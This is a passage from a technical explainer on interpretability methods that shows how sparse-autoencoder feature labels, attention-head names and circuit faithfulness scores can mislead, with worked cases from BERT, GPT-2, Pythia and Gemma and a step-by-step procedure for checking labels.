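Explainers usually see the passages on which a feature is most active, and a clear pattern in those passages can be an accident of the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from BERT, an older language model from Google. Neuron 221 in the model's last layer was most active on questions about the meaning of songs when the text came from Quora. In Wikipedia, it was most active on sentences that began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, the top sentences described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

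Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, though any one of the datasets would have led to a confident label. They also had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences were chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets from random directions in BERT's activations, which nobody would expect to represent anything. Part of the reason is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other.

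The opposite approach is to sample passages from the whole range of a feature's activity. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written this way worked better on weaker activations than labels written from the strongest passages, but some were too broad to mean much. One reads "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", followed by further qualifications, and scored 0.68 on detection. Labels written from the strongest passages were concise and specific but failed on weaker activations. Researchers would miss this failure if they tested the labels only on strong activations, as was common.

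A feature may also respond to several unrelated things (polysemanticity) while its label describes only one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles but whose label covers only Socrates. If the test passages are a random sample of ordinary text, probably none of them will mention either, and the label will get a perfect score. A balanced test like Paulo and colleagues' would catch this error if both topics were reasonably common among the active passages.

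In Zhang and Wang's test, the scorer reads a feature's label and three passages, on which the feature has low, medium and high activity, and must rank the passages by the feature's activity. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. They tested more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs and compared them by dominance, which is a feature's average share of the total activation. The scorer ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The most dominant quarter did worse than the rest in 65.2% of the SAEs.

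A gap of 2.3 percentage points is small, and two of the seven SAE designs did not show it. It is still unwelcome, because the scorer did worse on dominant features, which appear most often when researchers use an SAE to explain an output. The error rate itself matters more than the gap to someone reading a label, because even for the less dominant features, the scorer got the order wrong more than a third of the time.

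In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) propose a reason why SAEs merge concepts. An SAE can use only a few features at a time, so it can rebuild activations more accurately if one feature covers two concepts that often occur together. They prove this for a simplified model, not for real SAEs. They also derive conditions that any measure of polysemanticity should meet and check common metrics against them on SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma. None clearly meets the conditions, and automatic label scores do worse than far simpler measures. Averaging label scores is therefore a poor way to show that each of an SAE's features stands for one concept.

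### Exceptions that the label leaves out

A label can describe almost everything a feature responds to and still be wrong about when the feature is inactive. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 seems to mean "starts with S" and classifies such words with an F1 of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", which the model can spell.

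On the word "short", a different feature, 1085, is active instead. Its obvious label is "the word *short*", but it also carries the information that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by ablation. Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When they removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

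This pattern, called feature absorption, follows from the training penalty on using many features at once. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can store both the word and its first letter in feature 1085 and leave feature 6510 inactive, which gives the same reconstruction with one active feature instead of two. In a small simulation with four known features, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

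Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found it more often in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases in which the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature takes over.

Absorption makes two labels wrong. The label "starts with S" is too broad, and the label "the word *short*" omits part of what its feature contributes. Standard scores are likely to miss both errors, since "short" is only one of thousands of words that start with S. A more direct check is to train a probe for the concept and list the texts on which the probe succeeds but the feature is inactive. The problem is most serious when someone wants to use a feature as an alarm. Even if a name like "deception feature" is otherwise justified, the feature could be inactive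 on a kind of deception that has its own, more specific feature.

### Features that depend on the dictionary

Researchers choose the number of features in an SAE before training, and this choice affects which features exist to be labelled. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They compared the SAEs by adding features from a larger one to a smaller one. If a feature improved the reconstruction, it had captured something the smaller SAE lacked.

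In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 features (43%) had no close match in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". A close match here meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the features' directions. Lin and Liu report a lower share, "about a third", from the same work. The share depends on which SAEs are compared and on what counts as a close match.

Other features change scope with the size of the SAE. A general feature in a small SAE may split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which can be harmless. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L", and both are easy to label. Features can also combine. If a small SAE has separate features for "blue" and "square", a larger one may have a feature for "blue square", because training favors activating one feature over two.

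Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one. The second SAE broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts with descriptions such as scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Across features, the parts give only a rough account of the originals, explaining 55% of the variance in their directions. Still, when GPT-4o-mini was given the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

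The sentence "GPT-2 small has an Einstein feature" leaves out which SAE the feature belongs to. A more accurate version is "An SAE with 49,152 features, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, has a feature that is active on mentions of Einstein." This version is still true if another SAE lacks the feature.

Two features with different labels may also have nearly the same effect on the output, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for the model Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times in the test data and the second 57 times, with only seven overlaps. But when Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the activations at places where neither was normally active, both raised the logit of the same word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. "Definite articles" and "possessives" may be good labels for when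 the features are active, but readers could wrongly infer from them that the features have separate functions.

### Labels in networks that have learned nothing

A high label score is often taken as a sign that an SAE has found concepts that the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, so that the models contained nothing learned, and trained SAEs on them. They labelled 100 features per SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

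In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, but in small models the trained versions scored higher. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token in a trained model a new random starting vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that the high scores come from features that respond to particular tokens. Even a random network turns the same token into a similar pattern of activations each time, as long as the token's starting vector stays the same. An SAE can pick up these patterns, and a label like "the word *return*" then describes the feature accurately. Consistent with this, features in the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

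The labels for a random network's features may thus be correct, but researchers cannot infer from high label scores that the SAE has found what the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run the same analysis on a randomised model and also measure how abstract the features are.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to other methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the thousands of tests they ran, so a standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures.

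The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose parameters are random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some parts of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations but not results like the probe's, where information about the words survives in a network that has learned nothing about sentiment. The right check for those results is to compare the trained network with a randomised one. In the paper's own probing experiments, this comparison removed some findings and made others much smaller.

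Different baselines test different things. For example, randomising everything except the token vectors shows how much of a result was already present in those vectors. The paper calls passing such tests a low bar, because a finding can beat a random network and still have several incompatible explanations.

### Picking one feature out of thousands

The salmon problem also arises when someone searches an SAE for "the sentiment feature". With 32,768 features and a threshold of $p < 0.05$, about 1,600 would seem related to sentiment even if none were. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings.

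The method creates an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the real features do, but they carry no information about sentiment beyond what the real features already provide. A classifier then takes both sets as input and assigns each feature a weight. A useless feature is as likely to get a smaller weight than its copy as a larger one, so the number of copies that outweigh their features by a given margin is an estimate of how many features outweigh their copies by that margin through chance. The method selects the features that exceed the margin, which it sets high enough to keep this estimate below a chosen share of the selected features, in this case 10%.

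Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features from an SAE for Pythia-70M and 4,096 film-review sentences. The method selected 129 features. The paper suggests that researchers can report such a result as "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". That is too strong, because the 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, and any one set of 129 may exceed it. The paper also concludes that the other 75% of features carry no relevant signal. But the method limits false positives, not missed features, so an unselected feature may still be related to sentiment.

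The guarantee may also not hold, because it depends on an accurate model of how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, but SAE features are exactly zero on many texts. Even a perfect selection would show only that a feature is related to the sentiment ratings. A selected feature could respond to the word "boring", to exclamation marks or to the names of bad actors, so it would still need a label and a test of that label.

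### A procedure for checking a label

Before testing a label, the writer should make it specific enough that two people would agree on which texts it covers. The record should also name the model, the layer, the SAE and the feature's index. For example, the corrected label for feature 17,491 in GPT-2 small is "the word *keys*".

1. **Test inputs that the label covers.** Write sentences about house keys, piano keys and encryption keys, with the word in different positions and with and without a capital letter. Rare cases deserve as much space as common ones, since random text seldom includes them. The share of sentences on which the feature is active is the label's precision.
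2. **Test inputs that the label excludes.** Near misses such as "key", "locks" and "passwords" are more informative than unrelated text. Also collect passages from several datasets on which the feature is active and count how many contain "keys", which gives the recall.
3. **Include weak activations.** Divide the feature's range of activity into ten equal groups of passages and sample from each. If the label fits only the top group, it should say "most active on".
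4. **Compare with random baselines.** Score the same label on randomly chosen features to see how well it does by accident. For a claim that the model learned the concept, also train an SAE on a randomised copy of the model and see whether it has a similar feature. For a single word like "keys", it may well have one.
5. **Intervene on the feature.** Ablate or strengthen it, measure a change in the output that the label predicts, and do the same with other features of similar strength. This step is necessary only if the sentence claims that the feature affects the output.

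The number of test sentences limits how accurately a label's precision can be measured. With 20 sentences, as in Huang and colleagues' precision test, a measured precision of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.11. That is small enough when averaging over 300 labels, but too large to judge a single label. With 100 sentences, the standard error is about 0.05.

A feature that fails the first two steps may still have a clear effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fitted the texts on which it was active and its detection score was only 0.6. They therefore introduced an intervention score, which measures how much easier it is to guess a feature's description after reading text that the model wrote with the feature strengthened. On average, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly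 higher intervention scores. The label for a feature like the one in Gemma should describe its effect on the output, as in "strengthening this feature produces words about reputation".

A label that reflects the evidence for Chanin and colleagues' feature 6510 might read "Active on most words that start with S, but not on *short* (F1 0.81; Gemma-2-2B, layer 3, SAE with 16,000 features)." This is longer than "starts with S", but a reader who wants to build a classifier or a circuit on the feature would know about the exception.

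## Naming the parts of a circuit

A feature label describes when a feature is active, but an attention head's name usually covers more. "Name Mover Head" describes where the head attends and what it adds to the output, and implies what it is for. Researchers often have evidence for only some of these claims, and only from the task they were studying.

### Where the names come from

Some names come from attention patterns. A "previous-token head" gives its largest attention weight to the token just before the current one. Wang and colleagues named the Duplicate Token Heads this way because they attend from the second "John" to the first. The researchers found the same pattern on random tokens, but ran out of time to test whether the heads' parameters detect repeats and copy positions. The evidence is therefore stronger for where these heads attend than for what they signal.

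A second source is the logit lens, which projects a head's output onto the vocabulary. Researchers multiply the output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into logits. The result shows which words' logits the head raises or lowers. Wang and colleagues found that the Name Mover Heads tended to raise a name's logit more when they attended to that name more (a correlation above 0.81).

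The third source is patching on a narrow set of prompts. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how LLaMA-7B completes prompts that list the object in each box and then ask about one box. In one example, boxes X, Y and Z hold a document, a pot and a cross, and the model must name the object in Box X. They copied activations from a second prompt, whose answer was "cup", into a group of heads. If the model then answered "cup", which is not in the first prompt, the group carried the object itself. In another test, the answer to the second prompt was the third object in its list. If the model switched to "cross", the third object in the first prompt, the heads carried a position.

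Prakash and colleagues named three groups of attention heads, the Value Fetchers, Position Detectors and Position Transmitters, for what they found the heads do. They could not establish what a fourth group did, so they named it Structure Readers for where its heads attend. A reader cannot tell from the names that the last one has weaker support.

Researchers also reuse names from earlier work, and a reused name can describe a head's attention pattern correctly but suggest the wrong function. An induction head, as first described, finds the previous occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Wang and colleagues found heads with this attention pattern in the IOI circuit, but the output of those heads carries the position of the first "John" to later heads.

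### Published names that did not hold up well

Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that ran experiments on individual heads and described what each head did. They then compared its descriptions with published ones. When the two disagreed, they sometimes came to doubt the published name.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found an IOI circuit in Pythia-160M and identified head 2.6 as its previous-token head. In a later test on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

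With 150 examples, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the true share is probably no more than half. Still, 42% is much higher than we would expect from a head with no preference among dozens of earlier tokens. The head may also be reliable on IOI prompts, where it only has to pass information about the first "John" to the next position. The 42% is therefore evidence against "2.6 is a previous-token head" as a general description, but not against the head's role in the circuit.

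Haklay and colleagues also tested 40 Value Fetcher heads on 500 prompts. A head that fetches the right object should attend to it most, but 28 of the 40 did so in fewer than half the cases. Head 15.5 fits its name well. It attended most to the correct object in 90% of cases, and its output never favoured a wrong object from the prompt. Head 24.5 attended most to the correct object in 17% of cases, barely more than the 14% expected from picking one of seven objects at random, and its output favoured a wrong object in 66%.

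A third test replaced each head's activation with one from another prompt. If this makes the correct answer more likely, the head was interfering with that answer. This happened in 3% to 18% of cases, depending on the head, so most of the heads were at least not consistently harmful.

The name came from patching many heads at once, and a group can carry the right object even if many of its members don't. So it may be true that these heads together fetch the value but false that head 24.5 does. Four of the people who ran the new tests also wrote the original paper. They looked into these heads because the agent had disagreed with the published account, so we can't tell from these two cases how common wrong names are.

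### One head with several names

The appendix by Haklay and colleagues also lists the heads in several published circuits. Three of the circuits are in GPT-2 small, and some heads have a different name in each. The first circuit is for IOI. The second is for "greater-than", where the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The third is for acronyms, where the model supplies the last letter of "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer".

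| Head | IOI | Greater-than | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Induction | Year identification | |
| 5.8 | Induction | | Information bridge |
| 6.9 | Induction | Year identification | |
| 8.11 | | Year identification | Letter mover |
| 9.9 | Name mover | | Letter mover |

If head 9.9 copies names in one task and capital letters in another, it may simply copy whatever token it attends to, while earlier heads determine where it attends. Each label may be accurate for its task, but neither describes this general behavior.

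*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues against sorting heads into discrete named types, because doing so hides how they are related and because many heads do more than one thing. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) assigns roles to all 144 heads in GPT-2 small based on the ten SAE features most associated with each. It warns that a head with several roles may seem to have only one if that role dominates the ten features.

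A head's role can also change during training, so a name describes a head in one saved version of a model. Tigges and colleagues found that head 4.6 in Pythia-160M began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion. The circuit for the fully trained model includes it as an induction head.

### From negative name movers to copy suppression

The Negative Name Mover Heads, 10.7 and 11.10, usually lower the logit of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model "hedge" against mistakes that would produce a high loss.

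McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied 10.7 on ordinary web text instead. They found a more general behaviour with three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

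On IOI prompts, the Name Mover Heads predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so head 10.7 lowers the prediction of "Mary". The same behaviour helps with "love and war" but hurts here because the repeated word is the correct answer.

To measure how much of the head's work this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They compared the result with removing the head's direct effect on the output altogether:

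$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Each $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after the change. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The share came to 76.9%. An accurate summary is that copy suppression explains about three quarters of head 10.7's direct effect on GPT-2 small's predictions for web text. The remaining quarter is still unexplained.

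The label "negative name mover" correctly described what the head did on IOI prompts, but it was too narrow. It also suggested that the head works against the task, which is true only in some models. In the Pythia models, Tigges and colleagues found copy suppression heads that help with IOI. Both names in the prompt are already strong candidates when these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the one that appears more often, which is the wrong answer.

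The new name doesn't explain why such heads develop. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the hedging theory. But McDougall and colleagues also consider two other theories, and point out that "calibration heads" would be a poor name if the effect on confidence is incidental.

### The docstring circuit and a name its authors did not use

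*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) studies a small model that predicts argument names in the documentation of Python functions. For example, if a function takes the arguments `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and the documentation has already covered `load` and `size`, the next name should be `files`. The model got about 75% of such cases right.

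The model could do this in at least two ways. It could find `size` in the function's definition and copy the argument after it, or it could count the lines and copy the third argument. Both give `files`, so these prompts don't show which one the model uses. Heimersheim and Janiak therefore added unrelated arguments to the definition, so that counting would give the wrong answer. The model was still right in 56% of cases, compared with 17% for guessing. They concluded that it uses the first method but probably also counts to some degree.

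*Case Study: Docstring Circuit*, from a website that audits interpretability claims, criticises Heimersheim and Janiak for claiming "variable binding", a phrase they never use. Variable binding is the ability to keep track of which name belongs to which role, and the audit argues that the tested prompts could not distinguish this from copying by position. That would be a serious problem if Heimersheim and Janiak had made the claim, but they call the last two heads in the circuit Argument Mover Heads. The audit also misidentifies the model as GPT-2 small and overlooks the prompts with extra arguments. The website's index, *Case Studies*, also attributes the "variable binding" claim to Heimersheim and Janiak.

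The audit is right that the evidence wouldn't support that name. Ruling out line counting still leaves the matching method as a possible explanation. The model could copy whichever argument comes after `size` without representing what any argument is for.

Head 1.4 in the original post is a better example of a naming problem because it appears in the circuit twice, in different roles. In the function's definition, it attends to the last few tokens, like an imprecise previous-token head. In the documentation, it acts as an induction head. Heimersheim and Janiak tested it on short artificial prompts and found that its behaviour depended on the current token. It followed the induction pattern on the word "param", attended to nearby tokens on a comma, and was inactive on most other words. Either name would be wrong for one of its two roles, so they called it a multi-function head.

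### Swapping heads to test a grouping

The swap test that Haklay and colleagues applied to the IOI groups doesn't rely on anyone's description of the heads. For each pair of heads, it swaps the parameters that determine where they attend (KQ, for key and query) and, separately, those that determine what they add to the residual stream (OV, for output and value).

Let $P$ be the model's normal distribution over next tokens, $Q$ the distribution after a swap, and $M$ the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

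$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M),$$

and its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is zero when the swap changes nothing. The distance between two heads is the average for the two kinds of swap:

$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1, h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1, h_2)}\right)$$

A silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, and the grouping's score is the average over all heads.

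| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones on every task, though their score is close to zero on coloured objects (naming the colour of an object mentioned earlier). The agent's best run beat them on three tasks, but it was chosen from fifteen runs, and the acronym circuit has only eight heads.

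The test's main limit is that it checks groupings and not names. The Name Mover Heads would get the same score under any other name, and the entity-tracking groups score 0.17 even though many Value Fetchers don't fit their description. The test also covers only attention heads. It used 40 prompts from each task, so it can't show whether two heads differ on other inputs. Two heads that barely affect the output will seem similar whatever they do, because swapping them changes little. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

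### How to choose a name

These cases suggest a procedure for naming a head, with 9.9 in GPT-2 small as the example.

1. Describe the attention pattern and the effect separately. For 9.9, these are "attends from the end of the prompt to the correct name" and "raises the logit of the name it attends to". If there is evidence for only one, the name should cover only that one.
2. Decide what counts as a match, then report the share of inputs on which the pattern holds. Give the same figure for some other heads, since a share of 42% means little without a comparison.
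3. Test the head on ordinary text, including passages where it has little effect. Tigges and colleagues note that nobody had yet described what name movers do across all kinds of text.
4. Think of a rival name and find inputs on which the two disagree. If 9.9 is a general copier, it should also copy words like "table" when it attends to them. A head that moves only names should not.
5. If the name is for a group, run the tests on each member and list the exceptions.

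A head may have several behaviours. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes a head, 12.0, that mainly makes the model more likely to predict the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The paper also reports how often the head did other things, such as completing acronyms and copying earlier words. The name "successor head" is easier to defend when those frequencies are given with it.

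### Why researchers use provisional names anyway

Running all these tests before naming anything would slow exploration, and an imperfect name can suggest the next experiment. When Wang and colleagues suspected that some IOI heads were induction heads, the name implied that these heads should depend on previous-token heads in earlier layers, so they looked for such heads and found two. McDougall and colleagues started with heads that others had already called "negative" and found what those heads had in common.

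Names for roles also let researchers compare models whose heads have nothing else in common. Tigges and colleagues found name movers, S-inhibition heads and copy suppression heads in the IOI circuits of every Pythia model they analysed from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads gained and lost these roles during training, while the overall algorithm stayed much the same. A list of head numbers would have shown the changes in heads but not the stability of the algorithm.

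Provisional names cause errors when other people treat them as settled. Haklay and colleagues initially graded their agent against the published descriptions, so it could lose points for correctly noticing that head 2.6's attention was inconsistent. Writing "head 2.6 (previous-token on IOI prompts, not tested elsewhere)" would have kept the name useful and shown its limits to anyone who wanted to build a benchmark on it.

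## Saying that a circuit is the mechanism

A sentence about a whole circuit can be wrong even if every head in it is accurately named. "These 26 heads perform the IOI task" can be read as making four claims, each of which needs its own test. It may mean only that the heads are enough to produce the right answers, but many readers will also take it to mean that the model needs these heads, that no smaller set would work, and that no other set would either.

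### Four claims in one sentence

Let $m$ be a score on the task, such as the average logit difference. The full model scores $m(M)$. The score is $m(C)$ when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit $C$, $m(M \setminus C)$ when they ablate only the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ when they ablate both. The threshold $\tau$ is the lowest faithfulness that counts as enough, for example 0.9.

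| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit is enough by itself | $F(C) = \dfrac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$ is close to 1 |
| Necessity | The model fails without the circuit | $\dfrac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$ is close to 1 |
| Minimality | No smaller set is enough | $F(S) < \tau$ for every set $S$ with fewer components than $C$ |
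| Uniqueness | No other set of this size is enough | $F(S) < \tau$ for every other set $S$ of the same size |

Suppose heads A and B both copy the correct name to the output, and either one is enough. Head A alone is then sufficient and minimal. But it isn't necessary, because B still works when researchers ablate A, and it isn't unique, because B alone is also sufficient and minimal. A and B together are sufficient and necessary but not minimal. The Name Movers and their backups in GPT-2 small are a similar but less clear-cut example.

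A weaker test of minimality removes one component at a time and checks that the score falls. A circuit can pass this test even if a smaller set of different components would also be enough.

Researchers can also test sufficiency by running the model on a corrupted prompt, such as one with unrelated names, and restoring the circuit's normal activations to see whether the right answer returns. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that this is a different test, because the restored signal can also travel through connections outside the circuit.

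### The same circuit with different scores

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score of 87% for the IOI circuit is the simpler ratio $m(C)/m(M)$. To get it, they kept the 26 heads at the token positions where the circuit uses them. They replaced all other head outputs with averages over prompts that contain three different names. Miller and colleagues measured the same circuit again and varied the method:

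- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. At the circuit's own token positions, the median was well over 100%.
- Replacing activations with those from another prompt (resample ablation) instead of an average lowered the score. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for connections.
- Ablating at every token position, without exempting the positions that the circuit uses, lowered it.
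- The score was higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first, and it rose with the number of prompts behind the average.

A score above 100% means that the circuit produces a stronger preference for the correct name than the full model does, so the circuit probably lacks something that normally weakens this preference. The result raises some doubt about the published account, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections at specific positions, and the test that best fits this description gave a median far from 100%.

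Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report exact scores for this circuit and others in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They use the formula for $F(C)$ above and their own prompts, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 87%. Optimal ablation replaces activations with constants trained to keep the output close to the full model's.

| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
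|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, the published 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, 402 connections from an automatic search | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Docstring, the published 8 heads | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |

The choice of ablation changes which IOI circuit looks better. The published circuit scores closer to 1 than the automatic one under mean ablation, but the reverse is true under resample ablation.

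A small calculation shows how zero and mean ablation can disagree. Suppose a model has only two heads. Head A raises the logit of the correct name by 3. Head B raises the logits of all names by 2 on every prompt. The score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of "the", and both logits would be zero without the heads. The full model scores 5. If the circuit is head A alone, its faithfulness is

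$$\frac{3 + 0}{3 + 2} = 60\% \text{ with zero ablation,} \qquad \frac{3 + 2}{3 + 2} = 100\% \text{ with mean ablation.}$$

Mean ablation leaves head B's contribution intact because that contribution is the same on every prompt. Both scores are correct, but they measure performance on different tasks. The circuit has to make the model output a name and pick the right one under zero ablation, but only has to pick the right one under mean ablation. The scores also depend on the metric. If the metric were the difference between the two names' logits, head B's contribution would cancel and both ablations would give 100%.

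Miller and colleagues found this problem in a benchmark for automatic circuit search. The benchmark uses tiny transformers that researchers compile from a known program, so the true circuit should be known. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection is necessary under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods using resample ablation but graded them against an answer key that assumed zero ablation, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When the answer key also assumed resample ablation, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

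The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives $(3 + 1)/(4 + 0.5)$, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The percentage can become very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues found individual IOI prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

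They also found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same combination of methodological choices. A report of a faithfulness score should therefore state those choices, as in "Keeping these 26 heads at their specified positions, and replacing the other heads' outputs with averages over prompts with three different names, preserved 87% of GPT-2 small's mean logit difference."

### Right answers where the model is wrong

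A circuit can perform a task well and still be a poor account of what the model does. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts and found 884 on which it chose the wrong name. They then compared the published circuit's choices with the model's. Under mean ablation, the two agreed on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the prompts the model got wrong, the circuit gave the correct name. Overall agreement was still about 98.8% because the model made so few errors.

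Circuits found by automatic searches had the same weakness. They reproduced at least 97.3% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors, even though the searches were designed to find circuits that matched the model's output rather than the right answer.

One possible explanation is that errors tend to be close calls, which any disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close. The gap shrank in several other tasks but remained for all the IOI circuits.

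Better evidence comes from adding components to the circuit. A search found 63 additions, each a head at a particular token position, that raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With random additions of the same structure, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced this information with what the heads would have read from "snack", the right answer returned on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The published three-step account (find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other) gives the object no role. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted failures differently, but the failures they found on "the keys" also depended on the object.

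The 26 heads are therefore good evidence for a claim about how GPT-2 small gets IOI prompts right, but a claim about how it behaves on IOI prompts would also have to cover its errors. Not every circuit has this weakness. One automatically found docstring circuit was mediocre at reproducing both kinds of output, matching 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

### One circuit for two mechanisms

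"The mechanism" also implies that the model handles every prompt the same way. The usual search methods rely on this assumption, because they average each connection's importance over the whole dataset before choosing a circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when the assumption is false. They mixed two tasks in equal parts and searched for a single circuit. One mixture combined addition with entity binding, in which the model must name the object in a given box. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each circuit contains 5% of the model's connections.

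| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits fail on each other's prompts, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. But the circuit from the mixture does well on both, and nothing in its scores suggests that it combines two mechanisms. The evidence for that is in its connections, of which 15% are shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither.

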